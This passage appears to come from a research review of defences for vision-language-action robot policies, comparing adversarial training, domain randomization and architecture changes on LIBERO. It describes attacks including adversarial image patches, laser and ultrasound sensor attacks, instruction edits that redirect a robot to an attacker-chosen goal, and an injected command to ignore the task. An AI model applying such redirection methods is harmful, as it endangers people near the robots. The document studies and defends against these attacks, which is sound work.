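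The π0 results are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. Unlike the other two, π0 has a single policy for all four suites, so adding the Spatial update to that policy recreates the Spatial-hardened model. The trial therefore shows that hardening π0 on images from some suites protects it on others, but it doesn't test whether an update still works in a separately fine-tuned encoder.

Even for the other two policies, the transfer is between fairly similar settings. All the suites use the same simulated arm, and Spatial and Object were always the source suites. An update learned in LIBERO might help much less with a policy trained on a different robot or with a different camera position.

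### Coverage depends on the source defence

A transferred update resists the attacks that its source defence resists, but few others. Zhang and colleagues showed this on OpenVLA with updates from EDPA-AF and SARF, testing each against EDPA and the attention-hijacking AGSD patch.

| Source of the updates (SN-TRV) | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA-AF | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
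| SARF | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

Even direct EDPA-AF training on the target suite gave only 2.8% success under AGSD on Goal and 1.0% on Long, and rescaling its updates can't add robustness that the training didn't produce. Transferred SARF updates came within about two points of direct SARF training in every column. Under AGSD, this comparison may overstate how well the transfer works, because the directly trained policies may have faced re-optimized patches, as in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, while the transferred ones apparently faced fixed patches.

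### Matching weights and paying for the sources

Adding one network's weight changes to another makes sense only if each weight does roughly the same job in both. Two encoders with the same architecture may not meet this condition, because the units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. Networks trained from different random starting points may therefore store similar features in different positions. Consistent with this, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports that averaging the weights of independently trained standard and robust models fails. The LIBERO policies avoid the problem because, within each type of policy, the encoders started from the same pretrained weights.

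Two methods may help overcome this limit. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) reorder one network's attention heads, and then the units within them, to match another's before transferring a task vector. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) describes a method that uses rotations to match the internal activations of networks of different widths. Neither paper tests defences for robot policies, so moving a defence from OpenVLA to π0 remains speculative.

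The savings also depend on how many policies need protection. If only Goal and Long do, transfer saves no training steps, because hardening Spatial and Object takes 100,000 steps, the same as hardening Goal and Long directly. Direct hardening also gives slightly better results under the fixed attack. If all four policies need protection, transfer halves the total from 200,000 steps to 100,000. Each further policy with a compatible encoder needs no adversarial training.

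## Simulation trials: random variation against worst-case search

Domain randomization skips the worst-case search that EDPA-AF runs at every training step. The protection lost by skipping it depends mainly on how many input values can change. Most experiments that compare random variation with worst-case search on VLA policies use ordinary faults, such as camera noise and misplaced objects, so they are better evidence about robustness to such faults than about robustness to attacks.

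### How much a random sample can miss

Consider an output, such as the gripper's sideways movement, that depends linearly on $d$ input values. Each value can change by at most $\epsilon$, and each has a weight of the same size, $w$. If every change pushes the output the same way, it moves by $dw\epsilon$. If the changes are random and uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, they mostly cancel. Each has a variance of $\epsilon^2/3$, so the output's standard deviation is $w\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. The worst case is larger than this by a factor of

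$$\frac{dw\epsilon}{w\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}} = \sqrt{3d}$$

| What can change | Number of values | Worst case, in standard deviations of the random case |
|---|---|---|
| Six lighting settings | 6 | about 4 |
| A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels | 7,500 | 150 |
| A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 672 |

With six lighting settings, about one random draw in 64 moves the output in a given direction at least half as far as the worst case does, so a large training set would contain hundreds of such draws. For the patch, the chance of such a draw is less than 1 in $10^{400}$.

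Random patches also provide only a weak training signal. If the output is correct on clean images and the worst patch moves it by one unit, that patch adds 1 to the squared error, while random patches add only 1/22,500 on average. The corresponding average for random lighting settings is 1/18, which is easily large enough to affect training.

A real policy isn't linear, and some pixels matter more than others. If only 100 of the patch's values had any effect, the ratio would drop from 150 to about 17. The example also leaves out the harm a random patch does by hiding part of the scene.

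### Randomizing a simulator

Domain randomization was first used to transfer robot controllers from simulation to the real world, not to defend against attacks. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it back at least to 1997, when Jakobi proposed it for evolved robot controllers. The proposal was to randomize the simulator's unrealistic features completely and vary its realistic ones slightly.

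Tobin and colleagues made the approach work for deep networks that use camera images. Their detector, trained only on crude simulated pictures, located objects on real tables to within about 1.5 centimetres. A robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter.

Some kinds of variation mattered much more than others. The detector was much less accurate when trained on fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving out the distracting objects raised its average error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, but leaving out random pixel noise raised it only to 1.9. The useful kinds of variation were simple to describe. Each texture was a single colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern of two colours, so at most six numbers set its colours, and random draws can cover such a small space well.

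### Searching 25 scene settings

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared random variation with search in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. They varied 25 settings in LIBERO's Spatial tasks, including the positions of the objects, camera and light, and the table's colour. By the formula above, the worst case is about nine standard deviations out, so a search should help, but far less than it would for a patch.

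The trials used three methods to choose new scenes. The random method drew settings close to the defaults. The second method used CMA-ES, an algorithm that tests a batch of scenes and shifts the next batch towards those that make the policy fail most. CMA-ES needs no gradients, and *Eva-VLA* (2025) uses it to find harmful object positions, lighting and patches. The third method, Q-DEG, also searches for failures, but scores scenes higher if they produce unfamiliar activity inside the policy.

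Each method had 3,200 episodes, four per scene. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy on its own shortest successful episode from every scene where it had both succeeded and failed. Scenes where it always failed had no successful episode to imitate, so even the search methods trained on difficult scenes, not the worst ones. The table shows average success over new scenes from all three methods. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs action tokens.

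| Policy | Before | Random | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 37.3% | 43.0% | 33.2% | 44.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 49.7% | 61.9% | 57.5% | 74.4% |
| π0.5 | 56.8% | 63.1% | 74.3% | 76.0% |

CMA-ES, which searched only for failures, did worse than random variation on two of the three policies. It kept returning to a few similar scenes, so the policy learned from a narrow set. Q-DEG did best overall, though these averages include scenes it generated itself. The CMA-ES scenes allow a fairer comparison between Q-DEG and random variation. On these scenes, OpenVLA-OFT reached 75.8% success when trained with Q-DEG and 52.5% with random variation, and π0.5 reached 58.0% and 49.4%. For π0-FAST, random variation did better, at 38.5% against 29.8%.

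The range of the random draws also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues sampled evenly from everything the simulator allowed, π0-FAST had no scenes with both successes and failures, so it had nothing to learn from. The stronger π0.5 did have such scenes, and it averaged about 70% after fine-tuning, better than with the narrow range. Part of the apparent advantage of searching could therefore come from exploring more widely.

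### How Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA works

Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA, which they presented at ICLR 2026, mixes searching with sampling. It adds two terms to π0's ordinary flow-matching loss. One of them changes the demonstrated actions:

$$L_{\text{out}} = \max_{|\delta_i| \le 0.03} \big\| v_\theta(A^\tau + \tau\delta,\, o) - (A + \delta - z) \big\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the demonstrated action chunk, $z$ is the random noise from which refinement starts, $A^\tau$ is a blend of the two, and $\delta$ is the change to the demonstration. Three steps of PGD search for the $\delta$ that maximizes the network's prediction error, and training then reduces that error.

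For a single number in the prediction, the worst $\delta$ turns an error of $e$ into $|e| + 0.03$, ignoring the slight change to the network's input. The squared error becomes 16 times as large for an error of 0.01 but grows by only 21% for an error of 0.3. The term therefore puts relatively more pressure on small errors, although Guo and colleagues describe it as penalizing outliers.

The other term changes the policy's inputs and keeps the demonstrated action as the correct answer. A bandit algorithm chooses which type of perturbation to use at each step, such as dead pixels, a rotated image or a reworded instruction. Bandit algorithms balance options that have done well against options they have rarely tried. This one picks the type $i$ with the highest score at step $n$:

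$$r_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

The reward $r_i$ measures how much that type has recently raised the loss, and $n_i$ is the number of times the algorithm has recently chosen it. At step 1,000, a type chosen 10 times gets a bonus of 0.83, and one chosen 40 times gets 0.42. The published pseudocode, probably by mistake, gives the bandit the negative of the loss, which would make it favour the mildest type.

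After the bandit chooses a type of perturbation, a second PGD search changes the image's pixels by up to 8/255. The worst-case search therefore covers the type and these faint pixel changes, but details such as the angle of a rotation still appear to be random.

### What the ablations separate

Guo and colleagues tested several versions of the method on LIBERO under their 17 perturbations. In the table, "random variation" means π0 trained on randomly chosen input perturbations.

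| Test perturbation | π0 | Random variation | Without the bandit | Without action noise | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pixel noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 84.3% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 78.5% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 88.7% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 58.7% | 69.5% |
| Image rotation | 73.3% | 85.9% | 70.7% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
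| Image shift | 74.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Action perturbations (average of five) | 44.5% | 44.3% | 53.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| External force | 37.1% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 40.8% |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1% | 80.8% | 91.2% | 89.9% | 94.2% |
| Lighting | 94.3% | 89.0% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 76.6% |

The full method beat random variation by 14.8 points, but this gap combines the effects of searching and action-noise training, since the random version has neither. Removing only the bandit lowered performance by 7.3 points, which is the best estimate of what choosing the hardest type contributes. Removing only the action noise lowered it by 4.9 points. No ablation removes only the pixel search, so its contribution is unknown.

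Random variation raised the average over the six camera perturbations from 62.6% to 69.9%, though the full method reached 90.0%. The overall average for random variation fell below that of the undefended policy because it did worse with irrelevant objects and reworded instructions.

The random baseline may also have been weak. It did worse than the undefended policy on colour changes and motion blur, even though its training presumably included both. On rotated images, the version without the bandit did worse than the undefended policy, while the random version gained 12.6 points. Such erratic results suggest that retraining could change the figures considerably, and the published table has no error bars.

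For the action perturbations, the bandit did not change the average, while training on worst-case action noise raised it by almost five points. The full method still gained only 8.7 points at a noise level of 5% of the allowed range, where the original π0 failed completely. It handled pixel noise much better, gaining 74.7 points at a level of 35%.

The method also helped OpenVLA, whose average rose from 34.4% to 47.6%. Most of the gain came from a few types of perturbation. Success under Gaussian pixel noise rose from 0.8% to 60.9%, and success with dead pixels rose from 21.6% to 68.9%. Success rose by less than five points under each of rotation, shift and lighting changes.

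Guo and colleagues trained the policies on most of the perturbations used in the test. One exception they give is external force, a brief 200-newton push on the robot, under which the full method improved π0 by 3.7 points and OpenVLA by 3.2. They didn't optimize any of the camera or action perturbations against the hardened policy. The results therefore show that a partly worst-case training method can work well on random faults, but they don't cover the attacks where searching should help most according to the dimension example.

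### Random sampling with rising severity

A better-designed random method can compete with RobustVLA on such faults. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) draws perturbations at random and raises their severity in stages, first for instructions and then for images, before a final stage of training on clean demonstrations. It does not search for the most harmful input. The table compares the two methods on Guo and colleagues' camera perturbations.

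| Perturbation | π0, RobustVLA | π0, STRONG-VLA | OpenVLA, RobustVLA | OpenVLA, STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 69.5% | 93.3% | 38.1% | 69.3% |
| Image rotation | 94.4% | 94.5% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| Image shift | 92.7% | 93.0% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| Gaussian pixel noise | 93.8% | 81.3% | 60.9% | 1.0% |

The RobustVLA figures match Guo and colleagues' to the decimal, so they probably don't come from new trials. Small differences in set-up could therefore affect the comparison. Even so, random sampling did at least as well on three of the four perturbations.

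The failure on pixel noise is explained by the difference in noise strength. Guo and colleagues used very strong noise, with a standard deviation of 70 on the scale from 0 to 255. Xie and colleagues trained on weaker noise, which hardly affected even the undefended OpenVLA. In Xie and colleagues' own test with Gaussian noise, the undefended policy succeeded in 65.5% of trials and the hardened one in 65.0%. Training with random variation evidently has to include changes as severe as those the robot will meet.

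Choosing what to vary can also be difficult. *ReShoot* (2026) reports that randomly redrawing recorded demonstrations made policies more robust to camera shifts and sensor noise but not to lighting, even though many of the edits involved lighting.

### Lasers, interference and ultrasound

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on a robot's sensors. A laser can blind a camera or add coloured stripes to its picture, and a projector can show it false images. Electromagnetic interference can also add stripes, or join parts of different frames. Ultrasound can make a camera's stabilizer blur the picture. The researchers simulated these six effects on LIBERO's images at three strengths, based on recordings of real attacks or on descriptions in earlier research.

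Two other simulated attacks target the microphone that receives spoken instructions. One jams it, so the policy receives the instruction "None". The other adds a command to ignore the original instruction and not move. This command reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to 7% on the Spatial suite and 0% on the others, while π0 still completed at least 56.7% of episodes on every suite.

The defence in *Phantom Menace* covers only the camera attacks. Attacked images make up 30% of the training data. The paper calls this adversarial training, but by the usual definition it is domain randomization, because the type and strength of attack are random and there is no inner search.

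The next table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites and the six camera attacks at medium strength.

| Policy | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 27.7% | 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 86.6% | 95.8% |
| π0 | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| π0-FAST | 82.0% | 84.2% |

OpenVLA had the most room to improve, and how much it improved depended heavily on the attack. Success rose from almost zero to 44% under ultrasound blur and from 24% to 68% under laser stripes. It rose only from 42% to 45% under projected images, and only from 4% to 16% under interference that joined frames together. A wrongly joined frame may lack information the robot needs, which more random examples can't restore.

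All six attacks in this test were also in the training data. These experiments don't cover an attacker who optimizes a projected image against the hardened policy, which would be a much harder problem.

The team then carried out the attacks on a real Franka Panda arm, using lasers, a projector, interference and ultrasound. Each undefended policy tried to pick up and place a block ten times under each attack. π0 completed all ten trials without an attack, but at most one under each of laser blinding, projection, joined frames and blur. It completed three under laser stripes and six under interference stripes. The other three policies completed one trial in total across the six camera attacks.

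π0 did far worse on the real arm than in simulation, although *Phantom Menace* describes the two sets of results as closely matching. In simulation, its average success under the strong versions of the attacks was 91% for projection and 76% for joined frames. On the real arm, it completed one trial in ten under projection and none with joined frames. The real robot's task and training data were different, which may explain some of the gap. But if the simulated images are milder than the real ones, a policy trained on them may be less safe than it appears in simulation. The team didn't test the defended policies on the real arm.

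### Changing the network instead of the images

Both random variation and worst-case search require someone to decide in advance what might go wrong. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by redesigning the projector, the small network between the vision encoder and the language backbone. It adds no corrupted images to the training data, apart from the mild cropping and colour changes standard in VLA training.

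Each feature vector from the encoder has many channels, or positions in its list of numbers. StableVLA's new module measures which channels rise and fall together across the image, on the theory that channels describing an object will do so and channels carrying random noise won't. For a group of channels, it computes

$$Z = V\,\sigma\big(\tau\, Q^{\top}K\big)$$

where $K$ is the features themselves, $Q$ and $V$ are learned transformations of them, and $\tau$ is a learned scale. The product $Q^{\top}K$ measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together. The function $\sigma$ turns each result into a gate between 0 and 1, and the gates control how much of each channel reaches the output. Because this filtering can blur fine detail, StableVLA adds the result, at reduced strength, to the output of an ordinary projector.

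Fu and colleagues tested it with up to 19 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at three levels of severity. They compared it with VLA-Adapter, a nearly identical 0.5-billion-parameter model with an ordinary projector.

| Policy | Moderate corruption | Severe | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 76.9% | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| StableVLA | 89.1% | 80.8% | 67.4% |

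StableVLA gained an average of 20.6 points across the three severity levels. The 35.2% improvement that Fu and colleagues report is relative to VLA-Adapter's success rate. At the highest severity, StableVLA also did better on average than the much larger OpenVLA-OFT (58.9%) and π0.5 (62.7%).

Most of the gain depended on gating the channels independently. When Fu and colleagues made the channels compete for a fixed total instead, average success under corruption fell from 79.1% to 62.8%, not far above the ordinary projector's 58.5%. They also adjusted one training setting separately for each LIBERO suite and used VLA-Adapter's published weights on LIBERO instead of retraining it, so some of the gain could come from tuning.

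They repeated the comparison on a two-armed robot, corrupting its camera images with digital noise and blur, oil on the lens and a plastic cover over the lens. Averaged over four tasks, corruption reduced StableVLA's success rate by about 16 percentage points, VLA-Adapter's by 36 and π0.5's by 34. But without corruption π0.5 had succeeded in 82.5% of trials and StableVLA in 60%, so π0.5 still completed slightly more of the corrupted trials, about 48% against 44%.

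StableVLA is therefore a promising way to handle ordinary faults without predicting each one. But its defence against noise relies on the noise being unrelated across channels, and an optimized patch could make many channels change together. Fu and colleagues didn't test it against such a patch.

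## Simulation trials: perturbed and manipulated instructions

A VLA policy processes its instruction at every control step, so a change to the wording can affect a whole episode. Researchers have defended policies mainly by training them on varied text, and success rates on reworded or cluttered commands have risen considerably. But changing one word can also change the task itself, which image perturbations such as blur mostly don't do.

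### Which action should the policy learn?

These methods pair a changed instruction with the action from the original demonstration. Let $\ell$ be the original instruction, $\ell'$ the changed one, $o$ the camera images and $a^*$ the correct action. The training target is right only if

$$a^*(o,\ell') = a^*(o,\ell)$$

A rewording that keeps the meaning satisfies this condition by definition. Guo and colleagues argue that all their input perturbations satisfy it too, because the robot is still doing the same task in the same physical world.

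Adding a sentence about the floor tiles doesn't change the task, so the demonstrated action remains correct. But if an edit replaces "the black bowl" with "it" and the table holds several objects, the instruction may no longer specify what the robot should do. The best response might then be to wait or ask, and LIBERO's demonstrations include no examples of either.

Some edits change the request, for example by naming another colour or adding "not". Training on the original action would teach the policy to ignore words that matter. A command to ignore the original task is even harder to handle, because the right response depends on who added it. The robot should continue if an attacker added the command and stop if its user did, but the policy receives the same text in both cases.

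Text optimized to redirect a robot can still look like the original request to a person. In that case, the original action is the right target, even though the policy responds as if it had received a different request.

Deciding whether two instructions mean the same thing also takes care. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, had one language model paraphrase LIBERO's instructions and another check the results. One of the researchers then judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used in testing changed the task. Excluding these barely changed the measured drop in success, but training on them would teach the policy wrong actions.

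### What changed text does to undefended policies

VLA-Fool, a set of attacks built by Yan and colleagues, includes eight kinds of text attack. OpenVLA's average success under them ranged from about 18% to 60%. OpenVLA fails about a quarter of LIBERO episodes even without an attack, so the attacks don't account for all of these failures. Yan and colleagues scored every episode against the original task, even when the edit had changed the request. They found that edits which moved a sentence further from its original meaning caused more failures. This could be because the edits confused the policy or because the policy correctly followed the changed instructions.

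In *SABER* (2026), a language model learns from the outcomes of past episodes to make small edits that cause failures. Its edits lowered the average success of six policies from 93.9% to 73.3%. Success fell from 100% to 51.1% on the Goal suite, but by about nine points on Spatial and Object. Each policy had 15 episodes per suite, but a difference this large, repeated across all six policies, is unlikely to be due to chance.

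Li and colleagues help explain the difference between suites. They gave policies the instruction for a different task while leaving the scene and success condition unchanged. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96% of the Object episodes, because it could infer the task from the scene alone. On Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, every policy scored zero. A policy can therefore seem robust to rewording because it hardly uses the instruction.

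Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied a more demanding attack. The altered text must still read as the original command and not mention the attacker's task, yet the robot must finish in a state the attacker chose, such as with the bowl on the plate instead of the stove. Across nine policies, the attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of episodes in which the policy could do both tasks when asked plainly, with an average of 3.4 characters changed.

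These attackers could try many candidate instructions in the episode they were attacking. SABER's attacker was trained against only one of the six policies and was tested on tasks it had not seen in training. This probably explains much of the difference in attack strength.

In an example with π0.5, the attack worked mainly through the policy's internal representation of the destination word. Restoring the word's normal activations made the policy's first actions stop resembling those for the attacker's task. Defences that retrain only the vision encoder, such as EDPA-AF and SARF, are unlikely to stop this attack because they do not change how the policy processes words. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that policies ranked differently on robustness to paraphrases than on robustness to visual changes.

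### Training on paraphrases

OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned a version for each LIBERO suite on ten instructions, one per task, and the benchmark normally tests each version on the same ten. Li and colleagues trained the Spatial version for another 2,000 steps with 210 paraphrases and the original demonstrated actions. They gave a control version the same extra training with the original instructions. The table shows success over 250 episodes per condition.

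| OpenVLA on Spatial | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Paraphrase in an untrained style | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | not tested |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |

Training on paraphrases removed almost all of the loss, while extra training alone did not do so in the control. The last column indicates that the policy did not become robust by ignoring its instructions, because it would then have completed many more episodes when given the wrong one.

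The same recipe worked on Goal, where it cut the drop in success caused by paraphrasing from 36.8 to 4.0 points, while success with a wrong instruction stayed at zero. Adding a term that rewarded similar outputs for different phrasings, similar to the stability term in TRADES, gave no measurable further benefit.

This method does not search for worst-case phrasings, and its tests measure performance on average paraphrases, so some phrasings could still cause large losses. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a stove in every episode when told to "switch on the stove" but in 2% of episodes when the instruction called it a hot plate. A version of π0 trained on rephrased instructions still showed swings of up to 61 points. Watts and Cui instead used a language model to rewrite each instruction before the policy received it, following rules learned from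 a few training tasks. This raised π0.5's success on LIBERO tasks from its fine-tuning data from 93.6% to 97.8% without retraining.

Retraining may also need to target the part of the network that causes the failure. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that VLA-Adapter's language backbone preserved information about the correct task when instructions were paraphrased, but the action part of the policy used it badly.

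### Instruction results for Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA

Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA uses a bandit to choose the most harmful type of input perturbation. It includes three types of instruction change. Word changes replace terms with synonyms, and sentence changes alter the grammar. The third type, which the paper calls adversarial prompts, consists mostly of chatter, typing errors and irrelevant remarks. No algorithm optimized these distractions to make the policy fail.

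| Instruction change | π0 | π0, random variation | π0, without the bandit | π0, full method | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 78.7% | 78.8% | 77.1% | 91.3% | 57.7% | 58.7% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 72.3% | 83.6% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 76.1% |
| Adversarial prompts | 79.2% | 56.7% | 74.6% | 80.2% | 49.3% | 64.5% |

The full method improved π0's success by 12.6 points under word changes and 9.2 under sentence changes, but by only one point under adversarial prompts. It improved OpenVLA's success by only 1.0 point under word changes, but by 17.0 under sentence changes and 15.2 under adversarial prompts. The type of instruction change the method helped with most therefore depended on the policy.

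It is also unclear which component produced π0's gains. Under word changes, the version without the bandit reached 77.1%, the one without action noise 77.7% and the one without any input perturbations 81.5%, all close to the original policy. Only the complete method exceeded 90%. The components might depend on each other, but a single favourable training run could also explain the result.

Training with random variation lowered π0's success under adversarial prompts from 79.2% to 56.7%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the policy trained this way overfitted to a few easy perturbations. Random text can't be harmful in general, since Li and colleagues' paraphrases were also random variation. Li and colleagues changed only the instructions during training, while Guo and colleagues' random version also altered the images, and the two experiments used different policies.

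### STRONG-VLA's two stages

STRONG-VLA, a method from Xie and colleagues, trains policies on random perturbations of rising severity. Its first stage lasts 50,000 steps and perturbs text before images because the instruction determines what the robot should look for. The text part begins with sparse character errors, then adds injected commands to ignore the task, and ends with heavy corruption such as long strings of gibberish. The image part moves from noise and small obstructions to large obstructions, shifts and rotations. The share of perturbed examples also rises in both parts.

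The second stage trains on clean demonstrations for 8,000 steps at a tenth of the learning rate. It is meant to restore precise control without erasing the robustness already learned.

Xie and colleagues argue that clean and perturbed examples pull the weights in conflicting directions, so training on both at once works less well. They tested this on OpenVLA. The next table gives average success under the kinds of text perturbation used in training and under those held out for testing.

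| Training | Trained kinds | Untrained kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 44.9% |
| Everything at once | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| First stage only | 60.3% | 51.3% |
| Two stages, without rising severity | 62.6% | 51.9% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 55.8% |

Training on everything at once produced most of the improvement, and the full method added about three points. The two-stage version without rising severity did slightly worse than training on everything at once, so separating the stages did not help by itself. The full method's lead could be real, but confirming it would require repeated training runs.

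The measured gradients don't show much conflict either. In the original OpenVLA, the gradients for clean and text-perturbed examples had a cosine similarity of 0.092. Conflicting gradients would have a negative similarity. A value near zero means that a small improvement on one set of examples has little effect on the other.

The results by type of text are more informative than the averages. Each cell shows success before and after training across all four LIBERO suites.

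| Text perturbation | Used in training? | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands | yes | 50% → 68% | 2% → 81% | 51% → 89% |
| Gibberish, odd characters and symbols | yes | 45% → 68% | 91% → 96% | 59% → 89% |
| Small changes of wording | no | 60% → 64% | 90% → 91% | 90% → 90% |
| Irrelevant descriptions and repetition | no | 35% → 50% | 33% → 77% | 26% → 42% |

The gains carried over only partly to kinds of text not used in training. Placing descriptions of irrelevant objects before the instruction reduced π0's success rate to 3%, and training raised it to only 23%. Wording changes such as replacing "in" with "into" were too small to show much about robustness to real paraphrases.

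Xie and colleagues also compared STRONG-VLA with RobustVLA on one distracting phrase. π0 reached 88.3% with STRONG-VLA and 80.2% with RobustVLA, but the RobustVLA figure is Guo and colleagues' published average over a wider range of prompts.

STRONG-VLA trains the policy to continue its original task despite injected commands, which could also make a robot slower to obey a user who changes their mind. Xie and colleagues did not test for this. The hardened π0 must still follow ordinary instructions, because its average clean success of 92.5% means it completed at least 70% of Goal, but that doesn't show whether it would respond to a genuine correction.

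### Optimized text and adaptive attackers

None of these studies trains a policy on text optimized to make it fail and then optimizes new text against the resulting policy. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but the gains described so far are not evidence that a policy can resist redirection. The closest work is Zhao and colleagues' search for difficult physical scenes.

One obstacle is the amount of computation the inner search requires. PGD can change a pixel by a small amount, but an instruction consists of discrete symbols, and the harm a candidate instruction does may appear only after a whole episode. A trained attacker like SABER's could reduce this computation by generating text without a new search for every example, but it would have to be retrained against each hardened policy to provide an adaptive test.

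Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested only defences that clean up the text before the policy receives it. For π0.5 on Goal, the attacker redirected 95.1% of episodes without a defence and 31.8% with spelling correction. Replacing each instruction with the nearest known command lowered this to 7.4% and preserved 94.2% of clean success. They did not report re-optimizing the attack against these filters. Replacement also limits the robot to a fixed list of tasks, and Li and colleagues found that this method chose the wrong task for a quarter of the restructured sentences on Spatial.

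## Re-optimized and unfamiliar attacks on hardened policies

Most of the success rates given so far for hardened policies were measured with fixed patches optimized against the original policy. An attacker who obtained the hardened policy would optimize a new patch against it. When Zhang and colleagues optimized new patches against the hardened OpenVLA-OFT, EDPA-AF kept most of its benefit on the Goal suite but lost more than half of it on Long. EDPA-AF gave OpenVLA almost no protection against a patch optimized for a different objective.

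### Why a fixed patch overstates protection

An adversarial patch is optimized for one particular network. At each step, the attack raises or lowers each colour value according to the gradient, which depends on the network's weights. Hardening changes those weights, so some of these adjustments are wrong for the new network, even if it is just as easy to fool.

Suppose the policy's error depends linearly on the patch's $d$ colour values, which all have equally large effects. Let $a$ be the share of them that should move in the same direction for both networks. The fixed patch then pushes $ad$ values the right way and $(1-a)d$ the wrong way, so compared with a re-optimized patch it does

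$$\frac{ad-(1-a)d}{d} = 2a-1$$

times as much harm. If the two networks agree on 60% of the values, the fixed patch does only a fifth of the harm. The hardened network would look robust in such a test although its sensitivity had not changed at all.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a policy look more robust than it is. Xu and colleagues optimized EDPA patches on the base models and tested them on the versions fine-tuned for LIBERO. OpenVLA completed 25% of episodes, compared with none when they optimized the patches on the fine-tuned version. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 70% and 35%. Since none of these policies had been hardened, a 35-point gain against fixed patches after a defence may come mostly from the change in weights.

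### Defences that hid their gradients

Re-optimizing the patch doesn't guarantee a fair test, because the optimizer needs gradients that help it find a stronger attack. For a long period, new defences for image classifiers seemed to work mainly because they deprived attackers of such gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

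Some of the defences passed the image through a filter with no usable derivative. A simple attack ran the filter normally to get the network's output but computed the gradient as if the filter weren't there. Since the filter changed the image only slightly, this gradient was accurate enough to find a harmful input. Other defences added randomness, which attackers could average out.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide gradients. A model trained this way still classified 47% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031. This is mildly encouraging for EDPA-AF and SARF, which also add no filter or randomness, although training can make gradients uninformative by accident.

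The 2018 paper lists signs that this has happened. For example, an attack with full access to the network does worse than one without it, or allowing larger changes to the image doesn't make the attack more successful. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence can show none of these signs and still be unsound, because the list doesn't cover every way of hiding gradients. Many researchers had taken the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. The 2022 paper is about defences that inject random noise, but the point applies to any defence.

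### Re-optimized patches on OpenVLA-OFT

Zhang and colleagues optimized new EDPA patches against each version of OpenVLA-OFT, one for the main camera and one for the wrist camera, and applied both at once. The table shows the success rates. SN-TRV is the rescaled average of weight changes from hardening on Spatial and Object.

| Change to the encoder | Goal, fixed | Goal, re-optimized | Long, fixed | Long, re-optimized |
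|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update alone | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average | 76.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| SN-TRV | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| EDPA-AF on the target suite | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

EDPA-AF's improvement over the undefended policy shrank from 74 to 63 points on Goal and from 75 to 34 on Long. Much of the protection remained, but testing with fixed patches had greatly overstated it on the longer tasks.

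Every defence lost much more on Long than on Goal, and episode length again explains only part of the gap. If the risk per step were the same on both suites, EDPA-AF's result on Goal would imply about 75% success on Long, but the actual rate was 43.8%.

SN-TRV did slightly better than direct EDPA-AF training on Long and slightly worse on Goal. Both differences could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that SN-TRV is generally better. SN-TRV's advantage over the plain average is much clearer, at 20 points on Goal and 18 on Long, about the same as under the fixed attack.

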